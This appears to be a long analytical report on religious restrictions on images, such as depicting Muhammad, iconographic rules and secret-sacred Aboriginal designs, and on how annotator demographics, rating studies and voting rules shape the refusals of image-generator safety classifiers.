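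Muslim organizations disagreed. The director of the Minnesota chapter of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a civil rights group, called the showing of the images "sacrilegious and hate speech", according to Harvard Divinity School's *Hamline University and Islamic Art* (2024). CAIR's national office contradicted him, saying it had seen no evidence that López Prater acted with bigoted intent, according to Religion News Service's *CAIR says Hamline University teacher is not Islamophobic* (2023). In its *Statement*, the Muslim Public Affairs Council (MPAC) had already urged the university to reverse its decision.

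Scholars of Islam mostly supported the instructor. Omid Safi of Duke University, interviewed for Religion News Service's *An image of the Prophet Muhammad ignites an academic storm* (2023), presents such paintings to his students as Muslim devotional art and does not let them opt out. The historian Amna Khalid wrote that she was offended as a Muslim because the administrators had flattened the diversity of Islamic thought. The scholars Kayla Renée Wheeler and Edward Curtis thought the debate had paid too little attention to race. Wedatalla, who is Black and Muslim, had said she did not feel she belonged at a mostly white university. To a student in that position, disrespect for the Prophet may also feel like an attack on her own dignity.

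The administrators had combined two questions: whether a picture breaks a religious rule, and whether the person who shows it is hostile to the people who follow that rule. CAIR distinguished them in its national statement, saying that what it finds un-Islamic "is not necessarily Islamophobic" (quoted in the Star Tribune). Hamline University (2023) eventually conceded that its use of the word "Islamophobic" had been flawed. Its full-time faculty voted 71 to 12 to ask the president to resign, and she later announced her retirement.

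Gruber argues that Hamline privileged an "ultraconservative Muslim view" that matches a Western cliché about Islam. She is right that the university treated one position as the only one. But calling the objection "ultraconservative" probably makes it sound rarer than it is, and Gruber acknowledges elsewhere that many Muslims today think it is inappropriate to depict Muhammad. A student can sincerely hold that view without knowing that the Ottoman sultan Murad III commissioned paintings of him.

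Institutions may also restrict images because they expect protest, even if none has occurred. In Apollo's *Eye of the beholder*, a curator said that several Australian, Asian and American museums had not committed to an exhibition that included images of Muhammad because of the "perceived risk" of how Muslim communities would receive them. A developer who blocks all such pictures may also be anticipating protest, in which case the block is evidence about the developer's fears as much as about Muslim beliefs.

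### Giving a figure the wrong form

Hindus generally want pictures of their gods, but a picture meant for worship should follow certain rules. A central part of Hindu worship is *darshan*, in which the worshipper and the deity see each other. To make this possible, priests invite the deity into the image through a consecration ritual, and the opening of the image's eyes is often an important moment.

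Sanskrit manuals specify how to sculpt an image that a god can inhabit. They give its proportions, often in units based on the length of the face, its posture, the number of arms and what each hand holds. The *Brihat Samhita*, a sixth-century encyclopedia, warns that a badly proportioned image can bring misfortunes such as illness and famine. Some of the details also identify the god. Vishnu has 24 forms, which sculptors distinguish by which of his four hands holds the conch, discus, mace and lotus. A picture with two of these objects swapped may show a different form from the one the worshipper wanted.

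In practice, Hindus have accepted many images that do not follow the manuals. The image of the god Jagannath in his temple at Puri has huge round eyes and stumps for arms. Worshippers usually honour Shiva in the form of a *linga*, a plain rounded pillar. In the 1890s the painter Raja Ravi Varma began printing cheap pictures of the gods in the style of European oil paintings, and families hung them in their home shrines. The Arya Samaj, a reform movement founded in 1875, rejects the worship of images.

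Objections to how a sacred figure is depicted can also be about whether the artist respects it. Starting in 1996, Hindu activists brought criminal complaints against M. F. Husain, a celebrated Indian painter from a Muslim family, for showing goddesses naked. His defenders answered that Hindu temples are full of naked figures. In 2008 the Delhi High Court dismissed charges over his nude picture of Mother India, the country personified as a woman, in a judgment that discussed the long history of nudity in Indian art. The activists' complaint was therefore hard to state as a rule against nudity alone, and Husain's religion and presumed motives seem to have mattered too.

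Orthodox Christians also regulate the form of sacred images. Painters had sometimes represented Christ as a lamb, following John the Baptist's description of him. In 692 a church council ordered them to paint him as a man instead. *The Canons of the Council in Trullo* explains that the lamb was only a symbol of Christ, who had now come in person. The bishops considered an indirect image worse than a direct one, while many aniconic traditions consider direct images worse.

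The Great Council of Moscow applied similar reasoning to God the Father in 1667. Russian painters often showed him as an old man with a white beard, holding Jesus in his lap with a dove between them. *The Great Council of Moscow (1667) and Leonid Ouspensky (1902–1987)* (2021) quotes the council calling this "altogether absurd and improper". The council reasoned that painters could show Christ because people had seen him in the flesh, but could not show the Father because nobody had seen him. Painters could use a dove for the Holy Spirit only in scenes of Christ's baptism, because the Spirit had taken that form there. The council also wanted a skilled painter from the clergy to supervise the others.

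An earlier Russian council, in 1553–54, had approved pictures of God as a white-haired man, citing the prophet Daniel's vision of the "Ancient of Days" on a throne. The council of 1667 held that Daniel had seen the Son, but it allowed painters to give the Father white hair in scenes from the Book of Revelation. The theologian Leonid Ouspensky considered this self-contradictory. The Old Believers, who broke away from the Russian church over its 17th-century reforms, kept painting the bearded Father and regarded those icons as the traditional ones.

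Andrei Rublev's *Trinity*, the most admired Russian icon, shows three angels at a table. In 1551, a Russian council declared it the correct model for depicting the Trinity. But according to *To whom then will ye liken God?*, it was not canonical by the standards of Byzantine icon theology because it depicted an Old Testament vision. A generator trained on the most photographed Orthodox icons would therefore learn some images that Orthodox authorities have condemned.

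### Showing an image to the wrong people

Some traditions permit an image but restrict who may see it. Smarthistory points out that art history courses and museums routinely show everyone objects that worshippers made for particular believers, ceremonies or times of year.

Many Aboriginal communities in Australia have secret-sacred designs, objects and ceremonies that only initiated men, or only women, may see. The knowledge in them belongs to particular people, who gain the right to it in stages. Showing it to others can endanger the viewer, shame its custodians and weaken the ceremonies' authority.

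One such case reached an Australian court in 1976. The anthropologist Charles Mountford had published a book that included secret material Pitjantjatjara men had shown him in confidence decades earlier. Members of the Pitjantjatjara Council feared that women, children and uninitiated men would see it, and won an injunction that stopped the book's sale in the Northern Territory. The Pitjantjatjara men objected to who might see Mountford's pictures, but did not think the pictures were false or insulting.

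Aboriginal people have disagreed about which images to restrict. In the early 1970s, men at Papunya, a settlement in central Australia, began to paint ceremonial designs on boards and sell them. Other Aboriginal people objected that some of the paintings revealed too much, and the artists started to leave out or disguise the restricted parts.

Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities also avoid pictures of people who have recently died, because the pictures can distress the family or disturb the dead person's spirit. Australian broadcasters often show a warning before programmes that may contain such images. The length of the restriction varies, and families can lift it. When the Yolngu singer Gurrumul Yunupingu died in 2017, his family allowed his name and picture to be used publicly.

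The Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, restrict images of certain ceremonial objects. Katsinam are spirit beings who visit Hopi villages for part of each year, when initiated men embody them in dances. The dancers wear what outsiders call masks, but the Hopi call them "friends" and regard them as living beings. Children who have not been initiated should not see them apart from the dance. In 2013 a Paris auction house put dozens of these ceremonial objects on sale. The Hopi Tribe objected to photographs of them as well as to the sale, but a French judge let the auction proceed. Hopi carvers make and sell wooden katsina dolls, although some Hopi think that certain figures should not be for sale.

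Restrictions on secret objects and designs are probably the hardest for a developer to handle. A photograph of a restricted object looks like any other photograph, and once it is on the web it can end up in a training set. Training a classifier to recognize restricted objects would break the rule, because annotators would have to look at examples. The people who know which designs are secret may be unable to explain why without revealing part of the secret. A developer would have to ask communities which subjects to avoid and accept incomplete answers.

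### Degrading an image that is itself legitimate

Catholics objected to Andres Serrano's photograph *Piss Christ* (1987) because he had put a crucifix in urine. Showing a crucifix was not itself the problem, since Catholics keep them in their churches and homes. If honour paid to an image passes to the person it represents, as the bishops at Nicaea held, then presumably an insult does too. Protesters in France attacked a print of the photograph with hammers in 2011.

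Serrano describes himself as a Christian, and Sister Wendy Beckett, a Catholic nun and art critic, defended the work as a comment on how people treat Christ today. The photograph shows a crucifix in a warm golden glow. Viewers learn about the urine from the title, so a classifier that checked only the image would probably not flag it.

The political theorist Andrew March (2018) summarizes Islamic jurists' detailed reasons for condemning insults to Muhammad in *Can We All Treat Blasphemy as Taboo?*. The 14th-century scholar Ibn Taymiyyah thought that insults wrong the Prophet, who still has a right to honour after his death. He also thought they damage Islam, which depends on people's trust in Muhammad, and hurt Muslims who love him. Some legal schools punished such speech regardless of the speaker's intent. But even Ibn Taymiyyah held that Muslims who are not in power should respond with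 patience.

In September 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published cartoons of Muhammad, including one with a bomb in his turban. Large protests followed in many Muslim countries in 2006, and some became violent. News reports often explained the anger by saying that Islam bans pictures of the Prophet. Christie thinks the depiction did offend some protesters, but that the obvious intention to insult offended them much more. The same newspaper had turned down cartoons of Jesus in 2003 because they might offend Christians, which made matters worse.

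### Mahmood's account of the injury, and a reply

The devout Muslims whom the anthropologist Saba Mahmood interviewed about the cartoons spoke of grief rather than a broken religious rule. A man in his sixties in Cairo told her that he would have felt less wounded if the cartoonists had ridiculed his dead parents. Mahmood thought that both those who defended free speech and those who condemned blasphemy had misunderstood the offense, because both assumed that the cartoons had broken a religious rule.

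Mahmood explains this through the way many Muslims relate to Muhammad. They try to dress, eat, speak and walk as he did, out of love more than obedience, so that his example becomes part of who they are. She borrows Aristotle's term *schesis* for this kind of close relationship. In her view, the cartoons mocking Muhammad therefore wounded believers' sense of themselves, which is different from breaking a commandment not to make images.

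According to Mahmood, many secular Europeans could not understand how a drawing could hurt believers because they had inherited a largely Protestant idea of religion. In this view, religion is a set of beliefs that a person chooses, and a picture represents a sacred figure only by convention. Someone hurt by a drawing has therefore misunderstood it and should learn to read pictures properly. People who think this way will easily recognize racism as an injury but struggle to see an insult to a prophet as one.

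Mahmood also doubted that the law could help. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that mocked God, Jesus and Mary, partly because 87% of people in Tyrol, where a cinema had planned to show it, were Catholic. In 2005 the court upheld a Turkish ban on a book that offended Muslims. Mahmood concluded that judges who want to preserve public order tend to protect the majority's religion. A generator that refused only what upset most of its users would probably have the same bias.

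March replied to Mahmood in an essay for The Immanent Frame, a blog about religion and secularism. His main example was Emdadur Choudhury, a British Muslim who burned large model poppies during the two-minute silence for Britain's war dead in 2010. A court fined him £50. One witness, whose grandfather had fought in the Second World War, said that he "felt sick inside". March sees almost no difference between this reaction and the one Mahmood describes. He argues that if British judges can understand an injury to people's attachment to poppies, secular Europeans do not lack the concept. When they dismiss Muslims' pain, he thinks the more likely reason is hostility to Muslims.

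March also argues that understanding the injury does not settle what anyone should do about it. The Danish editors knew the cartoons would hurt, and partly intended that. For March, much depends on where and how people encounter an image. He considers a cartoon inside a newspaper less aggressive than a Swiss campaign poster that showed minarets as missiles, because the poster was pasted on walls and bus stops, where passers-by could not avoid it. In his later essay, he adds that people owe respect to one another but not to everything others revere. He still thinks that someone who cares about a Muslim friend has a reason not to mock Muhammad in front of that friend.

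March's example is persuasive evidence against the claim that secular people cannot understand this sort of injury, and it fits Rozin and colleagues' experiment with darts and pictures. A reader of March's essay pointed out that the poppy case is an imperfect comparison, because British remembrance ceremonies often take place in churches and involve clergy. March accepted this and wondered whether any national ritual could avoid resembling religion.

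Mahmood's account of what the injury feels like still holds despite this criticism, at least for the people she interviewed. She did not claim it explained all the protests, because she thought their causes were too varied for any single explanation. But she may distinguish too sharply between a wound and a broken rule. Ibn Taymiyyah wrote about hurt feelings and legal penalties in the same treatise, and some Muslims do believe that drawing Muhammad is forbidden in itself. The two objections have different consequences for an image generator. A reverent portrait of Muhammad breaks a rule against depiction just as a cartoon of him does, but if the wrong is contempt, a cartoon that never shows his face could be worse than the Tabriz painting.

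### What a generator would need to know

A blocklist of names could stop many requests for images of Muhammad, but it would be nearly useless for the other restrictions. A generator can often identify a picture's subject and check some aspects of its form, but it usually has little information about who will see the picture or what the user will do with it. The table lists the information a generator would need to respect each restriction. It does not address whether people outside a tradition should have to follow its rules.

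| Restriction | Subject | Form | Viewer | Purpose or context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making likenesses at all | Whether the picture shows a living or divine being | Whether a symbol or calligraphy could replace the figure | Which rule the user's own community follows | Worship, teaching or decoration |
| Depicting a particular figure | Who the figure is, even if the prompt gives no name | Visible face, veil, flames or no figure | Whether the viewer's community accepts such pictures | Private study, devotion or public display |
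| Giving a figure the wrong form | Which deity or saint, and which version | Correct proportions, posture, objects and symbols | Whether the viewer will worship with the image | Shrine, church, storybook or advertisement |
| Showing an image to the wrong people | Whether a community restricts the subject, which outsiders may not know | Which details carry secret knowledge | Initiation, gender and relationship to the custodians | Ceremony, season, period of mourning and any permission |
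| Degrading a legitimate image | What the image represents and who reveres it | Any combination with filth, sex, ridicule or selling | Whether believers can avoid seeing it | Satire, art, criticism or harassment, including the title |

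## How much do judgments of offensiveness differ across and within cultures?

People in Egypt and Brazil tend to find the same comments more offensive than people in China do, but individuals differ from one another much more than countries do. Much of the evidence comes from two large studies led by Google researchers, one of written comments and one of generated pictures. Neither study focused on religion, so both are better evidence about offense in general than about sacrilege.

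### Comments rated in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive they found social media comments. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and recruited at least 500 people in each.

| Region | Countries and number of participants |
|---|---|
| Arab culture | Egypt 225, United Arab Emirates 234, Qatar 57 |
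| Indian cultural sphere | India 444, Singapore 110 |
| Latin America | Brazil 237, Mexico 163, Argentina 149 |
| North America | Canada 378, United States 173 |
| Oceania | New Zealand 333, Australia 184 |
| Sinosphere | Vietnam 221, China 176, Japan 100, South Korea 43 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Nigeria 366, Ghana 164 |
| Western Europe | United Kingdom 305, Netherlands 138, Germany 109 |

*D3CODE* (2024) describes the dataset of ratings that the researchers released. All 4,554 items are English text, so the results apply to pictures only by analogy. Half are comments that earlier raters' toxicity scores suggested would divide opinion. Another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% express moral sentiments. Each participant rated 40 comments, including five harmless ones to catch careless raters. At least three people from every region rated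 each comment.

The average rating, on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), was 1.19 in the Arab region and 1.13 in Latin America, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The three exceptions were Western Europe with North America, sub-Saharan Africa with the Indian region, and Oceania with the Sinosphere. The regional differences remained when the researchers adjusted for participants' age, gender or social status, one at a time, and for their own method of selecting the comments.

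Countries within a region also differed. Egypt, India, Brazil and Argentina averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6. China's low average may partly reflect the ages of its participants, two-thirds of whom were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than in most other countries. The regional differences remained when the researchers excluded China.

Half of the participants also received a definition of extremely offensive language, which described rude or hurtful words meant to insult "a targeted individual or group". Regions differed somewhat less among people who saw the definition, but the gap remained, so different understandings of the word "offensive" don't fully explain it. The definition doesn't obviously cover blasphemy, though, because someone can mock a god without targeting any person or group.

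### How much do care and purity explain?

After rating the comments, participants filled in the moral foundations questionnaire. Davani and colleagues used the answers in a mediation analysis to test whether region affects ratings partly through people's moral concerns. Suppose people in one region find comments more offensive partly because they worry more about hurting others. Then region should predict how much people worry about harm, and people who worry more should give higher offensiveness ratings than others in their own region. If both are true, concern about harm accounts for (or "mediates") part of the gap between regions.

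Of the six moral concerns, only care and purity passed this test. The estimated effect of care (0.034 points) was about five times that of purity (0.007 points). The small effect of purity is a little surprising, because purity scores differed more between regions than scores for any other concern. One reason may be that the researchers took the comments from collections made to study toxic remarks, which mostly attack people. Purity could matter more for pictures that degrade something holy.

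Mediation analysis also cannot prove that moral concerns cause the ratings. Participants answered the moral questions after reading dozens of comments, some unpleasant, which could have affected their answers. In the Sinosphere, people with higher care and purity scores gave lower offense ratings, probably because of the unusual Chinese data. Atari and colleagues also found the purity scale the hardest to compare between countries.

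Davani and colleagues then split each person's score into their country's average and the person's distance from that average. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the figure was 0.05. The national averages had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that people's own values matter more than their country's norms. This seems reasonable for purity, but for care the estimated effect of the national average (0.27) was larger than the individual effect, and its lack of significance could easily be due to having just 21 countries to compare.

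The same study found that scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool that rates comments for toxicity, better matched the judgments of participants who cared strongly about harm. The scores matched the judgments of people who scored high on purity no better than those of people who scored low. A filter like this could miss much of what offends someone whose main moral concern is purity.

### Individuals differ more than countries do

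Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. Individual differences accounted for about 11 times as much variation as country and region combined. Most of the remaining variation presumably comes from the comments themselves and from people rating inconsistently.

Some of that 39.5% may reflect how people use rating scales rather than moral disagreement. One person may avoid high numbers while another uses them freely, so their ratings would differ even if they agreed about which comments were worst. The recruitment method probably also made countries look more alike than they are. Everyone used the same online platform and reported a high level of English, and a fluent English speaker in Cairo may have more in common with one in London than most Egyptians do.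 But these problems would have to be very large to reverse a ratio of 11 to 1.

### Pictures rated by 30 groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, did a similar study with pictures. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 generated images, each paired with the prompt that produced it. The pairs come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest in which people tried to get harmful pictures from image generators with innocent-looking prompts. The researchers classed 450 pairs as biased, 300 as sexually explicit and 250 as violent.

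They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. The age groups were Gen Z (18 to 27), Millennials (28 to 43) and Gen X (44 and over). Raters scored each picture from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it, and again for how harmful other people would find it. The dataset has 35,164 sets of answers, of which 31,980 concern the 1,000 pairs. The rest are almost certainly for five harmless test pictures that every rater saw.

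Black raters gave the pictures an average harm score of 1.20 when judging the harm to themselves, compared with 0.77 for White raters. The averages were 1.08 for women and 0.85 for men. After adjusting for age, gender and topic, a randomly chosen Black rater's score would be higher than a randomly chosen White rater's about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for Gen Z compared with Gen X. All of these gaps shrank when raters judged the harm to other people.

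Small average gaps can still change decisions about particular pictures. Companies often have only three to five people rate an image, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five. Out of 450 biased pictures, a panel of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters would probably flag 24 to 28 that a panel of everyone else would pass. That is at most about 6% of the pictures, but if a developer always used the panel that excluded a group, the errors would always affect that group.

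### Do members of a group agree with each other?

A group's average can be high even if its members disagree about which pictures are harmful. To find out whether a group has a shared view, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index from *GRASP* (2023). It is a simple ratio:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

Both kinds of agreement are on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An index of 1 means that people agree with members of their own group as much as with outsiders. An index above 1 means that they agree more with their own group than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the opposite.

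*GRASP* also applied the index to the comments in D3CODE. The table shows some of the highest and lowest results from both datasets.

| Group | Rated | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Gen Z | Pictures | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| Black, Millennial | Pictures | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| White, Gen Z | Pictures | 0.303 | 0.255 | 1.19 |
| Black, Gen X | Pictures | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 |
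| East Asian, Gen X | Pictures | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.83 |
| Latinx, Gen X | Pictures | 0.203 | 0.244 | 0.83 |
| Arab region, men | Comments | 0.129 | 0.109 | 1.19 |
| Arab region, over 50 | Comments | 0.190 | 0.179 | 1.06 |
| Indian region, women | Comments | 0.070 | 0.106 | 0.66 |
| Indian region, 30 to 50 | Comments | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.60 |

Younger Black raters had the most distinctive view of the pictures. The two groups of younger Black raters were the only combinations of age and ethnicity whose index was still significant after the researchers corrected for the number of groups tested. The index for Black raters as a whole was 1.12, which does not show the difference between younger and older raters. Women as a whole had an index of only 1.04.

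People in the Indian region agreed less with each other than with people in other regions, so it would be misleading to treat "what Indians find offensive" as a shared judgment. India's many religions and languages may be part of the reason. Differences in how people used the scale could also have contributed, and the index cannot separate the two explanations.

Agreement was low everywhere. Even young Black raters, the most cohesive group, reached only 0.33 out of 1, so two of them often disagreed. This is partly because the researchers in both studies deliberately chose material that people were likely to disagree about. People would agree much more about ordinary pictures, most of which offend nobody.

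Averages over hundreds of pictures can also hide a sharp split over one of them. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a DIVE item involving the n-word. All the non-Black raters called the picture unsafe and all the Black raters called it safe, although Black raters gave higher harm scores overall. Pictures of Muhammad may divide people just as sharply by religion. If so, a dataset with only a few such pictures would show almost no effect of religion on the average rating.

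### The gap between trained and ordinary raters

Before DIVE existed, five people with training in safety policy had labelled every picture as safe, unsafe or unsure. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) reported in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* that about 25% of the pictures were safe according to most of these experts but unsafe according to the more diverse raters. This gap was widest for biased pictures. But the diverse raters saw no harm in many pictures that the experts had marked as violent.

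Two automated safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, mostly missed the same kind of picture as the experts. Both classifiers and most of the experts passed 307 of the 450 biased pictures (68%), compared with 115 of the 300 explicit ones (38%). All of DIVE's pictures about religion are in the biased category, where the experts and classifiers missed the most.

Contestants had submitted every picture in DIVE as unsafe, and Rastogi and colleagues preferred the ones that had split the experts, so the 25% figure does not apply to ordinary generated images. For 366 of the 1,000 pictures, the contestant was the only person who had called the image unsafe. The researchers had no information about the experts' age, gender or ethnicity. The experts may have passed more of the biased pictures because they were following the policy, or because they came from groups that the pictures did not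 bother.

### Reasons that the form could not record

On the rating form, people could mark a picture as harmful because it was sexual, violent or a stereotype, or choose "other" and explain. The form had no option for sacrilege. Raters could also add comments, and Wang and colleagues studied the resulting 5,372 comments.

Many raters described a feeling, most often fear (233 comments), but also confusion (168) and sadness (62). Only 13 comments used the word "disgust", though others called pictures "gross" or "sickening". Some comments about fear were on pictures that the same rater had marked as not harmful.

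Raters also reacted to things that developers would usually consider separate from safety. Some found badly drawn faces disturbing, and one thought a distorted face showed pain. A believer could easily take a saint's deformed face as mockery when the generator simply drew it badly. Other raters judged the prompt, despite instructions to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." A single harm score cannot show whether a rater objected to the image or the prompt.

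Wang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort the comments by moral concern, and it classified 24.4% of them as having some moral content. Comments about purity, care or equality came with higher harm scores. Raters also agreed less about pictures that prompted comments on purity or care. The prompt words that best predicted comments about purity were mostly about sex and nudity, but they included "religious", which was also among the best predictors of comments about loyalty. Raters may therefore have judged religious content partly by whether it insulted a group.

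The comments do not represent the raters evenly. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each, producing at least a third of the total. The accuracy of GPT-4o's labels also depends on how well it interpreted short and often ambiguous remarks.

Some raters tried to judge pictures on behalf of people unlike themselves. One White woman objected to a picture because it "might be offensive to Argentinians". The form asked how harmful "others" would find a picture but didn't specify who they were, so a rater could imagine the general public, a minority or their own family. White raters rated the harm to others 0.38 points higher than the harm to themselves, compared with a difference of 0.15 points for Black raters. If a Christian rater flags a picture of Muhammad on behalf of Muslims, the score is evidence of what that rater thinks Muslims would find harmful.

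Wang and colleagues also tested whether raters differed only because they were more sensitive to pictures of their own group. When they removed the 350 pairs that were sexual or about gender, women's ratings still differed from men's by nearly the same amount. Removing the 200 pairs about race and nationality also barely changed the gap between White and non-White raters. So a devout rater might be stricter than others about pictures in general, even those unrelated to their religion.

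### Neither study recorded anyone's religion

Neither DIVE nor D3CODE includes raters' religion. Google's *Dataset Card for DIVE* (2025) lists their ethnicity, gender, age, country of birth, country of residence, nationality and employment status. The files that Davani and colleagues released for D3CODE give age, gender, social status, country and region.

DIVE's raters were ethnically diverse, but the researchers recruited only people in the United States or the United Kingdom who were fluent in English and had at least a technical or community college education. (The dataset card mentions Mexico as one answer to the question about residence, so a few raters may have lived elsewhere.) A South Asian rater in DIVE therefore probably lived in Britain or America, and may judge a picture of Krishna quite differently from someone in Bhubaneswar.

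The ethnic categories are also too broad for questions about religion. Rastogi and colleagues placed Middle Eastern raters in the "East Asian" group and Southeast Asian raters in the "South Asian" group. An Iranian Shia Muslim and a Japanese Buddhist would be in the same group, and any difference between their ratings would look like disagreement within it.

Religion was also a minor topic among the pictures, covering only 50 of the 1,000 pairs. Only 17 prompts contain a religious term. The religious pairs have roughly 1,600 ratings, about 32 per picture, or one from each of the 30 groups. The published examples, "muslim drinking" and "Cleric leading worshippers in prayer", both concern how a picture portrays believers. DIVE is therefore useful for studying stereotypes about religious people, but it cannot show how Catholics would react to a mocking picture of Mary.

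### Why a country is a poor stand-in for a faith

Researchers who have no record of people's religion can't reliably infer it from their country, for example by treating all Egyptians as Muslims or all Indians as Hindus. Davani and colleagues warn that a country is rarely a "monolith" in culture, and this is especially true of religion. About 14% of Indians, some 200 million people, are Muslim. Nigeria has roughly equal numbers of Muslims and Christians, so its average rating for a picture of Muhammad could fall halfway between the two groups' ratings and describe neither group.

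D3CODE assigned participants to countries by where they lived, and nearly half of those in its Arab region lived in the United Arab Emirates. Around nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, many of them from India, so some of the "Arab" ratings may well have come from Hindus or Christians from Kerala.

Having few raters per comment makes this worse. Suppose that three people from the Indian region rated each comment, and that 14% of the available raters were Muslim. Nearly two-thirds of the comments would have no Muslim rater from the region, even though the pool of raters matched the population.

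Religions also span many countries. D3CODE leaves out Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more than 600 million Muslims, and includes no country where most people are Orthodox Christians. The Muslims it includes live in places as different as Egypt, Nigeria and Britain, but the dataset provides no way to group them and test whether they agree. This matters because purity scores closely followed religion in Atari and colleagues' survey.

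Asking raters for their religion would help only partly, since even CAIR's national office and its Minnesota chapter disagreed about the Hamline case.

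## How do annotators' judgments become a model's refusals?

To keep an image generator from offending people, a developer has to turn many individual opinions into something a program can apply. Typically, the developer recruits annotators, gives them guidelines and combines their judgments into one label per picture. The developer then trains a safety classifier on the labels and chooses a threshold, the score at which the classifier blocks a request or a picture. Users see only the refusal. The annotators' sense of the sacred can affect it, but so can a written policy, a law or the text that a model learned from.

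### From recruitment to refusal

Projects often recruit whichever annotators are available. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a project in which six university students helped label training data for a text-prompt classifier as part of their coursework. They were about 20 to 25 years old, came from North America, Europe and Asia, and had all studied how computers process language. A group of models had already scored the prompts, and the students labelled the uncertain ones, whose average probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Each student took a different slice of that range, about 320 prompts, so most of the borderline prompts were apparently each labelled by only one person. A request for a picture of a prophet could easily be borderline, and its label would then depend on which student got it.

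Larger projects have similar limits. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), researchers recruited 550 people and had ten of them judge each situation by choosing the better of two actions. Most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain because that was where raters were available.

Next, the developer writes guidelines. The six students first labelled the same 30 prompts, and the team finalized its guidelines after seeing which cases were unclear. This is a sensible way to find ambiguous wording, but it only reveals problems that the pilot group notices. If none of the six had thought of sacrilege as a kind of harm, they would have agreed, and the team would have had no reason to mention it in the guidelines.

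Annotators usually disagree in their judgments. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by rating the prompt instead of the picture. The guidelines may be unclear, for example if they ban "offensive" pictures without specifying whether that includes a medieval painting of Muhammad. Or annotators may understand the guidelines but have different values. A developer can fix misunderstandings with better training and unclear guidelines with better wording, but when values conflict, the developer has to decide whose to follow.

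Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear wording and conflicting values are hard to separate in practice. If the developer clarified the guidelines by adding that respectful historical paintings of Muhammad are acceptable, annotators would probably agree more often, but only because the developer had taken the instructor's side in the Hamline dispute.

Developers aggregate the separate judgments into one label, typically by majority vote, which treats all three kinds of disagreement as noise. The classifier learns from these labels to score each new prompt or picture, giving, for example, 0.8 to one that closely resembles the examples labelled offensive. A few people's opinion of one picture can therefore affect the scores of many pictures they never saw.

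A classifier's labels also limit what it can find. For example, the filter released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 checked pictures for sexual concepts. Some newer classifiers read a written policy when they are used, so they depend less on old labels.

Finally, the developer sets the score above which the filter blocks a picture. A threshold of 0.3 stops more offensive pictures than a threshold of 0.8, but it also stops more pictures that are harmless. Some developers also train the model on people's ratings, so that it declines requests without a separate filter.

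### Twenty raters and one picture

Imagine a picture that offends 90% of the members of one religious tradition and 5% of everyone else. If *p* is the fraction of raters who belong to the tradition, the share of raters who should be offended on average is:

expected share offended = 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*

With 2 members among 20 raters, *p* is 0.1 and the expected share is 13.5%. With 12 members, the expected share is 56%. The table compares a majority vote with a rule that flags any picture that offends at least 10% of raters.

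| Members among 20 raters | Expected share offended | Majority vote | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Fine | Fine |
| 2 | 13.5% | Fine | Offensive |
| 10 | 47.5% | Fine | Offensive |
| 12 | 56% | Offensive | Offensive |

Under a majority vote, the label depends on who is in the pool. The expected share of raters who flag the picture exceeds 50% only when at least 11 of the 20 belong to the tradition it offends. No religion includes most of the world's people, so a pool that matched the world's population would normally approve the picture, whichever tradition it offended. Making the pool more representative would not help unless the developer also changed the voting rule.

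The 10% threshold flags the picture whether the pool includes 2 members of the group or 12, so the choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of pool. But a low threshold cannot make up for leaving a group out completely. If none of the raters belong to the group, this picture's ratings look the same as those of a picture that offends 5% of people everywhere.

The share of people who object will vary from one real panel to another. If people judge independently, a panel that includes 2 members of the tradition has about a 92% chance of reaching the two objections that the 10% threshold requires. A panel that includes 12 members of the tradition has only about a 74% chance of having a majority object, so roughly one such panel in four would pass a picture that offends nearly everyone in the tradition.

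Using the low threshold to protect small religious groups also means accepting many refusals that hardly anyone wanted. Many ordinary pictures might offend 5% of people, whatever their religion. About 26% of 20-person panels would include two or more people who objected to such a picture, so the developer would block about a quarter of these pictures.

The 10% here is a share of raters, not the classifier's blocking threshold. If the developer trains the classifier on majority votes, the picture that 13.5% of raters called "offensive" is labeled "fine", just like a picture nobody objected to. Lowering the blocking threshold later will not reliably recover the objection. Training on the share of raters who objected preserves the difference between 13.5% and zero, so the developer can still decide how to handle it.

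### Do raters leave a mark on the finished system?

The example assumes that a classifier reflects its raters. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found some evidence of this in the United States. The researchers asked 641 people to rate 15 social media posts and answer questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). People who valued tradition and obedience found swearing somewhat more offensive (0.25).

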